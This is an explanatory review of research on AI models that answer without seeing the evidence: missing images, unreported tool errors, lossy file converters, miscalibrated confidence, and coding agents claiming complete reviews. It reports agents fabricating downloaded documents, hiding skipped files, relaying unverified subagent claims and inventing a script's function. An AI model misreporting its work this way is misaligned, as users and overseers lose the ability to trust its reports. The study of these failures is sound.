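### How often the missing image doesn't matter

Mirages are also correct surprisingly often. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. Unlike the prompts in Phantom-0, the multiple-choice prompts here required the model to select an answer. The results therefore show how much a model can work out from the question alone, but not how often it would answer without the image or video if it could decline.

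The researchers also report how many questions three of the models got right without images on three of the benchmarks. The table converts those counts to percentages. Each cell gives accuracy without images, accuracy with images, and the first as a share of the second.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8 / 61.5 (71%) | 44.9 / 63.5 (71%) | 32.1 / 68.8 (47%) |
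| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9 / 65.5 (67%) | 49.2 / 65.9 (75%) | 37.9 / 77.8 (49%) |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9 / 76.0 (63%) | 49.6 / 68.0 (73%) | 44.6 / 81.0 (55%) |

Gemini 3 Pro depended on the images much more than the headline average suggests. On MicroVQA, it scored 32% without the images and 37 percentage points higher with them. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them.

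The shares also include lucky guesses. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so random guessing would score 20%, which is 31% of GPT-5.1's normal accuracy. If we subtract those 20 points from both of its scores, GPT-5.1 keeps about half of the remaining accuracy without images instead of two-thirds, which is still a lot for questions that are supposed to require an image.

In a further experiment, Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen in training, it beat the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. From the text alone, it had learned which answers tend to go with which questions in that benchmark.

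If a model can answer correctly without the input, its confidence can match correctness without it too. The researchers measured accuracy but didn't ask for numerical confidence. Had GPT-5.1 stated 44% confidence for every answer it gave on MedXpertQA-MM without images, it would have been almost perfectly calibrated. Confidence could also distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model sees none of the images, but the wording of half the questions hints at the answer, and it gets 80% of those right and 20% of the rest. If it states 80% and 20% confidence accordingly, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.80.

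The same can happen with files. Suppose 100 users each ask about the timeout in an attached configuration file, but every upload fails. Eighty of the files keep the default of 30 seconds. An assistant that tells all 100 users "30 seconds, and I'm 80% sure" is perfectly calibrated. But each user asked about their own file, and the 80% is only the rate for configuration files in general.

### Assuming an image and guessing openly

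Asadi and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy changes when it behaves as though it had an image. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without images, using two prompts. The usual prompt implied that there was an image. In the other, they added that the image had been removed and asked the model to make its best guess from its knowledge and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks. Across the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher with the usual prompt in 23, higher with the second prompt in five, and tied in two.

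The model had no image with either prompt, so the wording must have changed how well it used the clues in the question. Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, and this result suggests that the method misses some of them. An evaluator who scores only accuracy would prefer the prompt under which the model doesn't admit that the image is missing.

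Asadi and colleagues also infer that the model has two ways of operating, a cautious one for open guesses and another in which it constructs a scene and draws on associations it doesn't use when guessing. The experiment can't establish that. The added sentences told the model that the image was missing, but also to rely on its knowledge and explain itself, and either instruction could have lowered accuracy. Asking for a guess from knowledge might, for example, discourage a model from using patterns in how test writers phrase the correct option. The comparison also covers only one model. And the small text-only model reached high accuracy though it can't process images, so a high score without images is not in itself evidence that a model imagined a scene. The researchers acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

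Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied two openly available models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They asked each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled its response with the image "mirage-like", since the image seemed to have made no difference. If the model said it couldn't answer without the image, they labelled its response with the image "non-mirage-like". They then trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of response using the model's activations while the image was present.

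On a set of short radiology questions, probes that compared matched pairs of responses were right 97% of the time for Ovis and 96% for Qwen. On MedXpertQA, where the questions contain more background, the figures were 71% and 76%. Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that models sometimes answer from clues in the text and sometimes form a false internal image, which would be more likely when the text offers few clues. However, detecting that a response is mirage-like doesn't show that the model has formed an image. Testing that would require changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the described image changes, and the researchers leave such causal tests to later work.

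### Missing files and broken tools

A model that answers a question about a missing image may have no sign that anything went wrong, but an agent that tries to open a missing file usually gets an error message. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents tell the user about such problems. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and set up each task to go wrong in one of five ways. GPT-5 judged the final responses, and an agent that guessed or made up data counted as honest if it said so.

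| What went wrong | What counted as a failure | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file reader was broken | Not mentioning it | 62.5% | GPT-4.1 27.5%, Kimi K2 97.5% |
| The file lacked the information | Not mentioning it | 76.4% | Llama 3.1 405B 55%, Kimi K2 90% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | Llama 3.1 405B 2.5%, GLM-4.5 90% |
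| There was no tool for downloading the document | Not mentioning it | 72.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 30%, two models 97.5% |
| The document did not exist online | Not mentioning it | 58.4% | GPT-5 0%, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 82.5% |

The last average comes from the 11 individual results, although the paper prints 60.7%. In that task, which resembles a request to read a dead link, the agents wrote a document themselves in roughly 45% of cases and saved it as if they had downloaded it. GPT-5 never did this and always reported that the document was missing. But in a very similar situation, where the download tool was missing, it failed to mention this in 72.5% of cases.

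The records of these runs contain messages such as "Dose found: None", followed by an answer that gives a specific dose. The agent therefore had evidence in its context that the information was missing. Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their definition only requires that the final report looks more successful than the work was, so meeting it doesn't show that a model intended to mislead anyone. The researchers suggest that agents may treat error messages as minor setbacks because their instructions don't cover how to respond to them.

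Some of the failures came from the required answer format. Many tasks called for a fixed format, such as the letter of one option, which leaves no obvious place for a warning. When the researchers dropped this requirement from the first two kinds of task, the failure rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. Software that uses a model's output often requires a fixed format, and that format should include a way to report a missing file.

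Telling models to avoid guessing and to report problems also helped, cutting the failure rate from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM. In the Phantom-0 experiment, however, telling models to rely on the visual evidence made mirages more common. The models and tasks were different, but the wording may explain the contrast, since telling a model to rely on the evidence implies that everything is there, whereas asking it to report problems suggests that something may be missing.

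If a user asks a coding agent about a file that isn't in the repository, the agent will get an error when it tries to open the file, but it may not tell the user. A chat assistant without access to the repository wouldn't get that error. A model can also introduce a false reference itself, by writing code that imports a library whose plausible name it made up. Installing the library will normally fail and expose the mistake, unless somebody else has registered a package under that name. That package could be malicious.

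### Text files and newer models

Asadi and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that combine images and text, but Guo and colleagues' agents also answered without text files they were supposed to read, so the basic behaviour isn't peculiar to images. How often such answers are right depends on how predictable the content is. Even among images, supplying the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten kinds of material that Ahmed and colleagues used. A model can easily guess a default timeout but not an invoice number, so the 70–80% from the image benchmarks is a poor guide to questions about such details.

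The models in the Phantom-0 and agent experiments are now at least a generation old. For text, some of the best newer evidence comes from developers' own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, or all but about 31. Another 500 prompts required tools that the model didn't have, such as one for reading files. Mythos Preview handled 84.8% of these correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 35.1% correctly, and the later Opus 4.6 did worse, at 26.0%.

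Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". This finding comes from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores for Mythos Preview. Both sets of results come from Anthropic, which makes the models.

Independent results for newer image models are much worse. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3. The models saw each question with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The paper reports mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%, but these are percentages of all the questions, including the quarter that had the right image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Of the questions with a black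 or wrong image, even the best model answered about 76% as if it had the right one, and the worst answered all of them that way.

These figures are consistent with Anthropic's, because most of the inputs were wrong rather than missing. When Miah and colleagues asked the models to classify the image before answering, the more capable ones caught many mismatches, while the weaker ones still accepted most images. Guo and colleagues' agents had similar trouble with text. They failed to mention the problem more often when a file lacked the answer than when they couldn't open it. A user who attaches the configuration file from another project may therefore be less likely to get a warning than one whose upload fails.

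## When only part of the evidence reaches the model

Even a successful upload can leave out the line that matters. Suppose `gunicorn.conf.py` sets a timeout of 30 seconds, but the script that starts the server runs Gunicorn with the option `-t 120`. Command-line options override the configuration file, so the server's real timeout is 120 seconds. An assistant that reads the whole configuration file and answers "30 seconds" has reported the file's setting correctly but given the wrong timeout for the server.

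### From the disk to the answer

A document usually goes through five steps before it is used in an answer, and each step can lose information. The assistant searches for the document, software converts it to text, a tool selects part of the text, the model reads that part, and then the model combines what it read with facts from other files.

| Step | Example of a loss | What the model has |
|---|---|---|
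| Search | A search for "timeout" doesn't match `-t 120` in the start script | A list of matches that looks complete |
| Conversion | The software skips the footer of a manual, which states a pressure limit | Clean text without a visible gap |
| Selection | The tool returns the first 30 pages of a contract, and page 40 has an exception | The first 30 pages, sometimes with a note that there are more |
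| Reading | The model overlooks a line in the middle of a long input | Every word, including that line |
| Combination | The model applies a rule that a newer document has replaced | Two documents that both look valid |

The model can notice some of these losses more easily than others. A folder listing may show files it hasn't opened, and a tool can report how many lines it left out, but a converter that skips a footer usually leaves no trace of it. When the model misreads or wrongly combines passages, the evidence is still in its context, so rereading it may help.

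### What office-file converters drop and add

Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are archives of smaller files, which hold the body text, footers, comments and number formats in separate places. Office programs assemble these into the page a person sees, but a converter has its own rules for which parts to read and in what order. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used open-source converters by putting unique strings in the places where these files can hold text, then searching the converters' output for them. In 31 kinds of place, at least one converter's output differed from what Office shows by default. In 19 of these, converters exposed text that a person wouldn't see, and in the other 12 they dropped text that a person would see.

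Converters for Word files fail mainly by dropping text. Two of the six that Li tested left out headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In one example, the footer of a pump manual gives the maximum safe pressure as 80 psi. A model that receives only the body of the manual can write a summary that is correct in every sentence but omits the safety limit.

PowerPoint converters mainly add text that doesn't appear in the slide show. One of them, markitdown, passed on nine kinds of such content, including speaker notes and hidden slides. Word files can contain hidden text too. Li gives the example of a compliance report with a hidden sentence claiming that a vendor has passed SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Some converters present this sentence as ordinary text.

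With spreadsheets, the problem is often the form of a number. A cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because its format scales the value down to thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet converters passed on the stored number. Li treats the displayed number as the correct one, which suits the test file. But in an ordinary budget headed "in thousands of dollars", the stored million would be the true amount, and a model might wrongly apply the heading to it and report a billion.

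To check whether conversion alone could change an answer, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the converted text and asked neutral questions about it. Given markitdown's version of the manual, all three models answered in all ten trials that the document didn't state a maximum pressure. When the text included the limit, they answered 80 psi every time. They also reported the hidden SOC 2 claim as fact, and none of them flagged the spreadsheet total of 1,000,000. Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, but the converter had left those unscaled too, so they added up to the total.

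"The document doesn't state a maximum pressure" is a claim about the whole document, even though it sounds cautious. A model that has received only part of a file has much better evidence for what that part contains than for what the whole file leaves out.

The features that cause these problems are common. In a sample of 2,229 real files, Li found footers in 56% of Word documents, footnotes in 13% and hidden text in 7%. Speaker notes appeared in 71% of presentations, and 7% of spreadsheets had a number format that materially changed a value. These figures measure how often a converter could lose or add something, which would not always change an answer, since many footers contain nothing a user would ask about.

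Products from the same company can handle the same file very differently. When Li tested eight products on files designed to exploit these differences, Claude's chat assistant adopted the false reading in 80% of trials and the coding agent Claude Code in 24%. Google's Gemini assistant did so in 100% of trials and its coding agent Antigravity in 22%. The two coding agents often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, which let them find a footer or a number format that a standard converter ignores. The test used only a few documents, all designed to mislead, so these percentages don't estimate how often the products misread ordinary files.

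### Confidence when evidence is hard to find

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis Sánchez of the company Toryx measured how sure models are when they have to find the evidence themselves. Sánchez wrote a "data room", a folder of synthetic financial documents such as credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates, and designed 41 questions to require two to five linked look-ups each. For example, to decide whether a fund may buy more of something it already holds, a model must find the mandate in force on the date of the meeting, the clause that limits concentration and the fund's current value.

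Six models answered each question three times in each of two conditions. The folder contained only the relevant documents in one condition and everything in the other. The models searched with their own tools and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files that supported the answer. The test didn't score abstention, and no model declined to answer.

The table gives each result for the relevant documents first and the full folder second. The accuracy figures are Sánchez's. The average confidence and calibration error are calculated from the published results for four ranges of confidence. Both leave out 14 full-folder answers that gave no usable confidence number, all of which were wrong.

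| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% → 78.9% | 98.5 → 97.7 | 0.16 → 0.19 |
| Fable 5 | 89.4% → 77.9% | 91.8 → 88.2 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% → 80.5% | 91.5 → 88.9 | 0.03 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% → 74.0% | 92.4 → 85.1 | 0.07 → 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% → 67.5% | 99.9 → 93.8 | 0.15 → 0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% → 74.0% | 95.6 → 94.5 | 0.14 → 0.21 |

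All six models were less accurate with the full folder than with only the relevant documents. Average confidence also fell, but by less than accuracy, so calibration got worse for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence changed least. With only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or above. With the full folder, it did so for 118. Fable 5's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Its full-folder answers at 90 or above had an average confidence of 93.5, and 88.9% of them were right.

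Low-confidence answers were rare and usually wrong. Across the six models, 64 full-folder answers had a stated confidence below 80, and 47 of those were wrong. Of the 659 answers at 80 or above, 120 were wrong. Those 120 made up 72% of the 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and a user would be unlikely to check them because their confidence was high.

Models also differed in how useful their confidence was for finding errors. A user who verified every full-folder answer that Qwen3.8-Max gave with confidence below 90 would check 47 answers and catch 27 of its 32 errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the more accurate of the two, the same rule would lead the user to check only five answers and catch four of 26 errors.

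The full folder also caused some models to run out of their search budget and answer from what they had found so far. This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol 25 times, and only 11 of those answers were right. The model gave only five full-folder answers a confidence below 90, so at least 20 of these 25 were at 90 or above. Cutting its search short therefore had little effect on its stated confidence.

The "CW" ("confident wrong") column in Sánchez's results is easy to misread. It counts every wrong answer that a model gave freely, whatever its stated confidence, and leaves out wrong answers that the model was forced to give after the budget ran out. On this measure, Fable 5 scores 5.7% with the full folder and Qwen3.8-Max scores 26.0%. Counting wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80 or more instead reverses their order, with 15% for Fable 5 and 12% for Qwen3.8-Max.

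The study's greatest weakness is its grading. A program marked an answer as correct if it contained the expected text or number, so it rejected some correct answers for their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Sánchez reviewed a sample of the grades without knowing which model had written each answer, and found that two of the 41 questions were defective. A third question was graded partly on a detail it didn't ask for. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers at 80 or above falls from 72% to about 50%. Rejecting correct answers makes a model look more overconfident than it is, so the calibration errors in the table are probably too high as well.

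The sample is also small. Without the two defective questions, only Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro show a fall in accuracy clearly larger than chance would explain. The models tended to fail on the same questions, and a single author wrote the documents and reviewed the grades. The results are good evidence that confident errors persist in this kind of work, but weak evidence for ranking the models.

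The design also doesn't show where a model went wrong. It may have missed the right document, found it without receiving the relevant passage, or misread or wrongly combined what it received. Longer chains of look-ups were harder even when the folder held only relevant documents. All six models then got every two-step question right, but only 55–86% of the five-step ones. With the full folder, they got 92–100% of the two-step questions right and 38–71% of the five-step ones. Some errors therefore probably came from combining evidence rather than from failing to find it.

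### Accurate tables and an invented script

Sánchez also recorded errors that Fable 5 made on 3 September 2026 while helping with the manuscript in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model produced accurate tables from the files of experimental results, but in the same tone it falsely claimed that a script called `rebuild_paper1a_strong.py` generated the questions with long chains of look-ups. It also wrongly said that the paper had no test of such questions, and it wrote a list of objections that a hostile reviewer might raise, based on an unverified description of the set of models.

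Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in this account of the experiment, challenged the model and checked the source documents. Fable 5 then replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." It added that it had invented the statements "to sound complete". This explanation is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the error happened. One would have to check the tool calls in the transcript to find out whether the model had read the script before describing it.

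The accurate tables may have made the false description more convincing. A user who checks several figures against the files and finds them all correct has some reason to trust the rest of the response. But figures copied from a results file and an explanation of what a script does can rest on different evidence, even in the same paragraph. Sánchez therefore argues for receipts, which link each claim to the passage that supports it. This one case can't show how often Fable 5 makes this kind of error.

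### Claims about a whole repository

A software repository may contain thousands of files, so a coding agent usually answers after reading only parts of it. Suppose a user asks whether anything in the project overrides the timeout in `gunicorn.conf.py`. The agent searches for "timeout", finds only the line in the configuration file and answers that nothing does. This is false because the start script passes `-t 120`, but that flag doesn't appear in the search results. The agent needs only one line to show that an override exists, but to show that none exists it has to check every place where one could be.

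A model can also answer questions about a repository correctly without seeing any of its code. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) reports that, on earlier sets of repository questions, models with no access to the code often scored almost as well as models that could explore it. The models had probably learned about the projects in training. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can find and use information in a repository.

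To build a better test, the researchers behind *SWE-QA-Pro* had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer questions without the repository. They compared the results with reference answers that Claude Code had written with access to it. Because some models score higher than others overall, they standardised each model's score on each question:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here s is the model's score on the question, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its scores. A high z means the question was unusually easy for that model without the code. The researchers used the z values to favour questions that require exploring the repository. The final set has 260 questions about 26 lesser-known projects. A newer model may still know some of the answers from training, so the filter could become less effective over time.

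*Code-QA-Bench* (2026) separates understanding of the code from memory of the documentation by testing models under three conditions, including one that supplies only code. Comparing the conditions is important because the scores alone don't show whether an answer is grounded in the code. A second model judges the agent's answer using the question, a reference answer and a list of points to cover. One of its three scores rewards references to specific files and functions, which a model may be able to name from memory. The judge doesn't receive the transcript, so it can't check whether the agent opened those files.

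*RepoProbe* (2026) takes questions from real discussions on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and checks each answer against a checklist. It found this method more stable than asking a judge for a single overall score. It also reports a persistent gap in leading models between how fluently they explain a repository and how well the evidence supports what they say. A developer who judges an explanation by how well it reads could therefore easily trust it too much.

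### False descriptions of code changes

Developers often share a code change as a "diff", which lists the lines they removed and added, with a few lines around them. Assistants use diffs to write commit messages, which summarise a change, and review comments, which point out problems in it. A diff shows only part of the program, so a model that comments on it may have to guess what the rest does.

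Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, examined 1,596 commit messages and review comments from three small models trained to write them. They classed 43–47% of the review comments and 14–22% of the commit messages as hallucinations. Those totals include comments that only repeat the code or fail to do the task, such as a "review" that only summarises the change. Text that conflicts with the code shown, the category closest to a false description, made up 24–27% of review comments and 13–20% of commit messages.

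One comment suggested replacing the name `orderPathKey`, which didn't appear in the change. A commit message said that a change fixed a problem in "protocol version 3", but the added line applied only to versions below 3. Both contradict text that the model had received, so they are reading errors. Other comments depended on something outside the diff, such as the default value of a setting. For two of the models, the annotators marked more than 40% of review comments as "unsure", partly because claims like these can't be verified from the diff alone.

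The models' internal confidence did little to help detect hallucinations. The best single measure had an AUROC of 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages, where 0.5 is chance. Combining several measures raised these to 0.69 and 0.75. Another example, in which one model wrongly advised the developer to pass `tlsClientConfig` to a function, suggests why confidence can mislead. Both the old and the new code already passed it, but the name still received a high score, as expected for a word the model could copy from the diff.

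These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of their cost. The error rates therefore don't apply to current assistants such as Fable 5. It is still useful to look for the same types of error, since any model that sees only a diff lacks the rest of the program.

### How well confidence matches correctness in code

Code is useful for measuring calibration because researchers can run tests to see whether it works. In an early study, *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) found that when a model completed a line of code with an average token probability above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time. Calibration errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.73 across tasks and models. The early code model Codex was well calibrated when judged only on whether it predicted the next token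 correctly, but a line of likely tokens can still contain a bug.

Spiess and colleagues also used the Brier skill score, which makes results easier to compare when some tasks are harder than others:

skill = (B_ref − B) / B_ref

B is the Brier score and B_ref is the score for always stating the overall accuracy, as Always-60 did. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always stating that accuracy, and a negative score is worse. When GPT-3.5 rated its own line completions, adding similar examples to the prompt raised its skill from about 0 to 0.15. Another remedy is Platt scaling, which uses past answers known to be right or wrong to fit a curve from raw confidence to the chance of being right. It can correct general overconfidence, but it needs test results from similar code.

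Confidence scores for individual lines may be more useful to a reviewer than one score for a whole program, because the reviewer could use them to decide which lines to read first. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) found that agreement between several samples was a well-calibrated signal for single lines, but only after Platt scaling. The signal's skill score was 0.19 on the dataset that the researchers considered most relevant to practice.

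Asking the model how confident it is works less well, at least for small models. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* compared five measures of uncertainty on programming tasks, using three small code models. P(True) with several samples correlated most strongly with correctness, while the other measures, including stated confidence, correlated only weakly. Using these measures to decide when a model should try to correct its own code brought no reliable improvement.

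Calibration also gets worse when the code has to fit into an existing repository. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next for code free of security flaws. The models were overconfident on self-contained tasks and more so on tasks in repositories. The researchers attribute the difference to connections between files. These models are older or smaller than today's leading models.

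Part of the measured overconfidence on the self-contained tasks may come from a mismatch between the question and the scoring. The researchers told each model to assume that its code worked and then asked how likely it was to be secure. But they counted code as secure only if it also passed functionality tests. Suppose half of a model's programs work, and 90% of those are secure. A perfectly calibrated model would answer 90%, but only 45% of its programs would count as secure, so it would appear overconfident by 45 percentage points.

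As with Always-60, a model can be well calibrated on average but underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, addressed this by requiring confidence to match correctness within groups of similar tasks. They grouped code by complexity, length and programming language, and a piece of code could belong to several groups.

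For each group g, they sort answers into bins of similar confidence and calculate

error(g) = Σ P(bin | g) × (accuracy − confidence)²

The sum runs over the bins, and P(bin | g) is the share of the group's answers that fall in each one. Multicalibration requires this error to be small in every group, with more tolerance for rare groups because the data say less about them. One of the methods that Campos and colleagues tested adds a fixed correction for each group to the original confidence:

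new confidence = old confidence + Σ λ_g

The sum covers every group the answer belongs to. The method chooses the corrections λ_g that give the lowest Brier score on answers already known to be correct or incorrect. This only ensures that average confidence matches accuracy in each group. Other methods in the study also correct the individual bins.

Campos and colleagues tested three openly available reasoning models on programming problems. Multicalibration improved the skill score by 1.03 over raw token probabilities and by 0.37 over ordinary calibration methods. Since a skill score can't exceed 1, a gain of 1.03 means the raw probabilities were less useful than assigning every answer the same confidence.

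The problems asked for single functions, so these results don't show whether the method works for claims about files. But the same calculation could group claims by whether the assistant opened the file. For Always-60, the method would add 30 points to the confidence of claims from opened files and subtract 30 from that of guesses about unopened ones, so its stated confidence would match Split's. The correction requires knowing which files the assistant opened, which can be read from the transcript.

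## Claims to have read, checked or finished

When a coding agent finishes a job, it usually tells the user what it did. It might write, "I read all the configuration files, and nothing overrides the timeout." The claim about overrides can be wrong because a search missed `-t 120` in the start script. The claim about reading the files should be much easier to get right, since the agent can check it against its own tool calls.

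In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it hadn't run. Developers now look for such false claims in their own tests. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

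### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues built a test called OverclaimBench to measure how often agents misreport the extent of a review. It has five tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud infrastructure settings (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan for a software team, based on its backlog (519 files)

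For each task, the agent writes a one-page brief and is prompted to explain how it scoped its review. Each task's files fit in the context window of every commercial model tested, so these models didn't skip files for lack of room.

Twelve models did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs. The eight commercial models worked in their developers' own coding tools and the four openly available ones in Claude Code. A program counted the files each agent had touched, under the lenient rule that one line found in no other file was enough for a file to count. When an agent had missed at least one file, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or falsely claimed a complete review.

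Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the untouched files in 27.5%, and admitted leaving them in 19.6%. The last three columns of the table are percentages of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
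| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
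| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually did not mention the files it had skipped. Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but when it missed some, it claimed a complete review about three times out of four. Ranking the models by false claims alone would make Grok look much more candid than it was.

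On these tasks, claims to have read every file were false more than half the time. If all 366 runs that touched every file also claimed a complete review, there would be 775 claims including the 409 false ones, and 47% would be true. If fewer of those runs made the claim, the share would be lower.

In one run, Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and told the user it had read all of them in full. Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had seen under 10% of the material were roughly as likely to say they had reviewed everything as agents that had seen almost all of it.

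The benchmark counts a run as complete if the model saw at least part of every file, so it misses some false claims. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol told a user that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing part of every file but only 57% of the lines. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the model read less than half of the lines, so a stricter definition of reading would probably raise the number of false claims.

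### What the user doesn't learn

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

The missed files probably explain this difference better than the false claims do. All the incomplete runs together missed 57.5% of the defects, almost the same share as the overclaiming runs alone. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because many admissions came from the proofs, where defects were harder to spot. An honest report is therefore no sign of a better review, but it is useful because the user knows to check the remaining files.

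Opening the right file was nearly always necessary for finding a defect. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when every line needed to identify them had reached the model, and 1.8% otherwise. Even with all the necessary lines, they missed 16.8%, which shows that a model can read a passage without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one of the defective proofs on its own and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in corrected form without noting the change.

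In those approvals, the model also said that every step had a justification and that it had checked the argument line by line. But the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of verifying the text. The assistant that guesses Gunicorn's default timeout makes a similar mistake, but the model reviewing the argument had the text in its context. A transcript can show that an agent opened a file, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent checked what the file contained.

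### Dividing the work among several agents

Many coding tools let an agent delegate parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues tested three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models on the same five tasks. They required subagents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
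| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that hid the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews much more thorough, but agents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. Even so, the number of reports that hid a gap, whether by a false claim or by silence, fell from 276 to 183 out of 600. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents don't improve honesty, which is true of the incomplete reviews.

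The drop in candour may partly reflect smaller gaps. Judging by the averages, an incomplete review left about 23% of the files untouched without subagents and about 8% with them, and a small gap is easier to overlook. The main agent may also know less about what happened, because it sees the subagents' summaries and not necessarily the files they opened. Anthropic acknowledges, in a system card that Smyth and colleagues quote, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The evidence against a false claim may then be in a subagent's transcript, outside the main agent's context.

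### Demanding tasks and a model as judge

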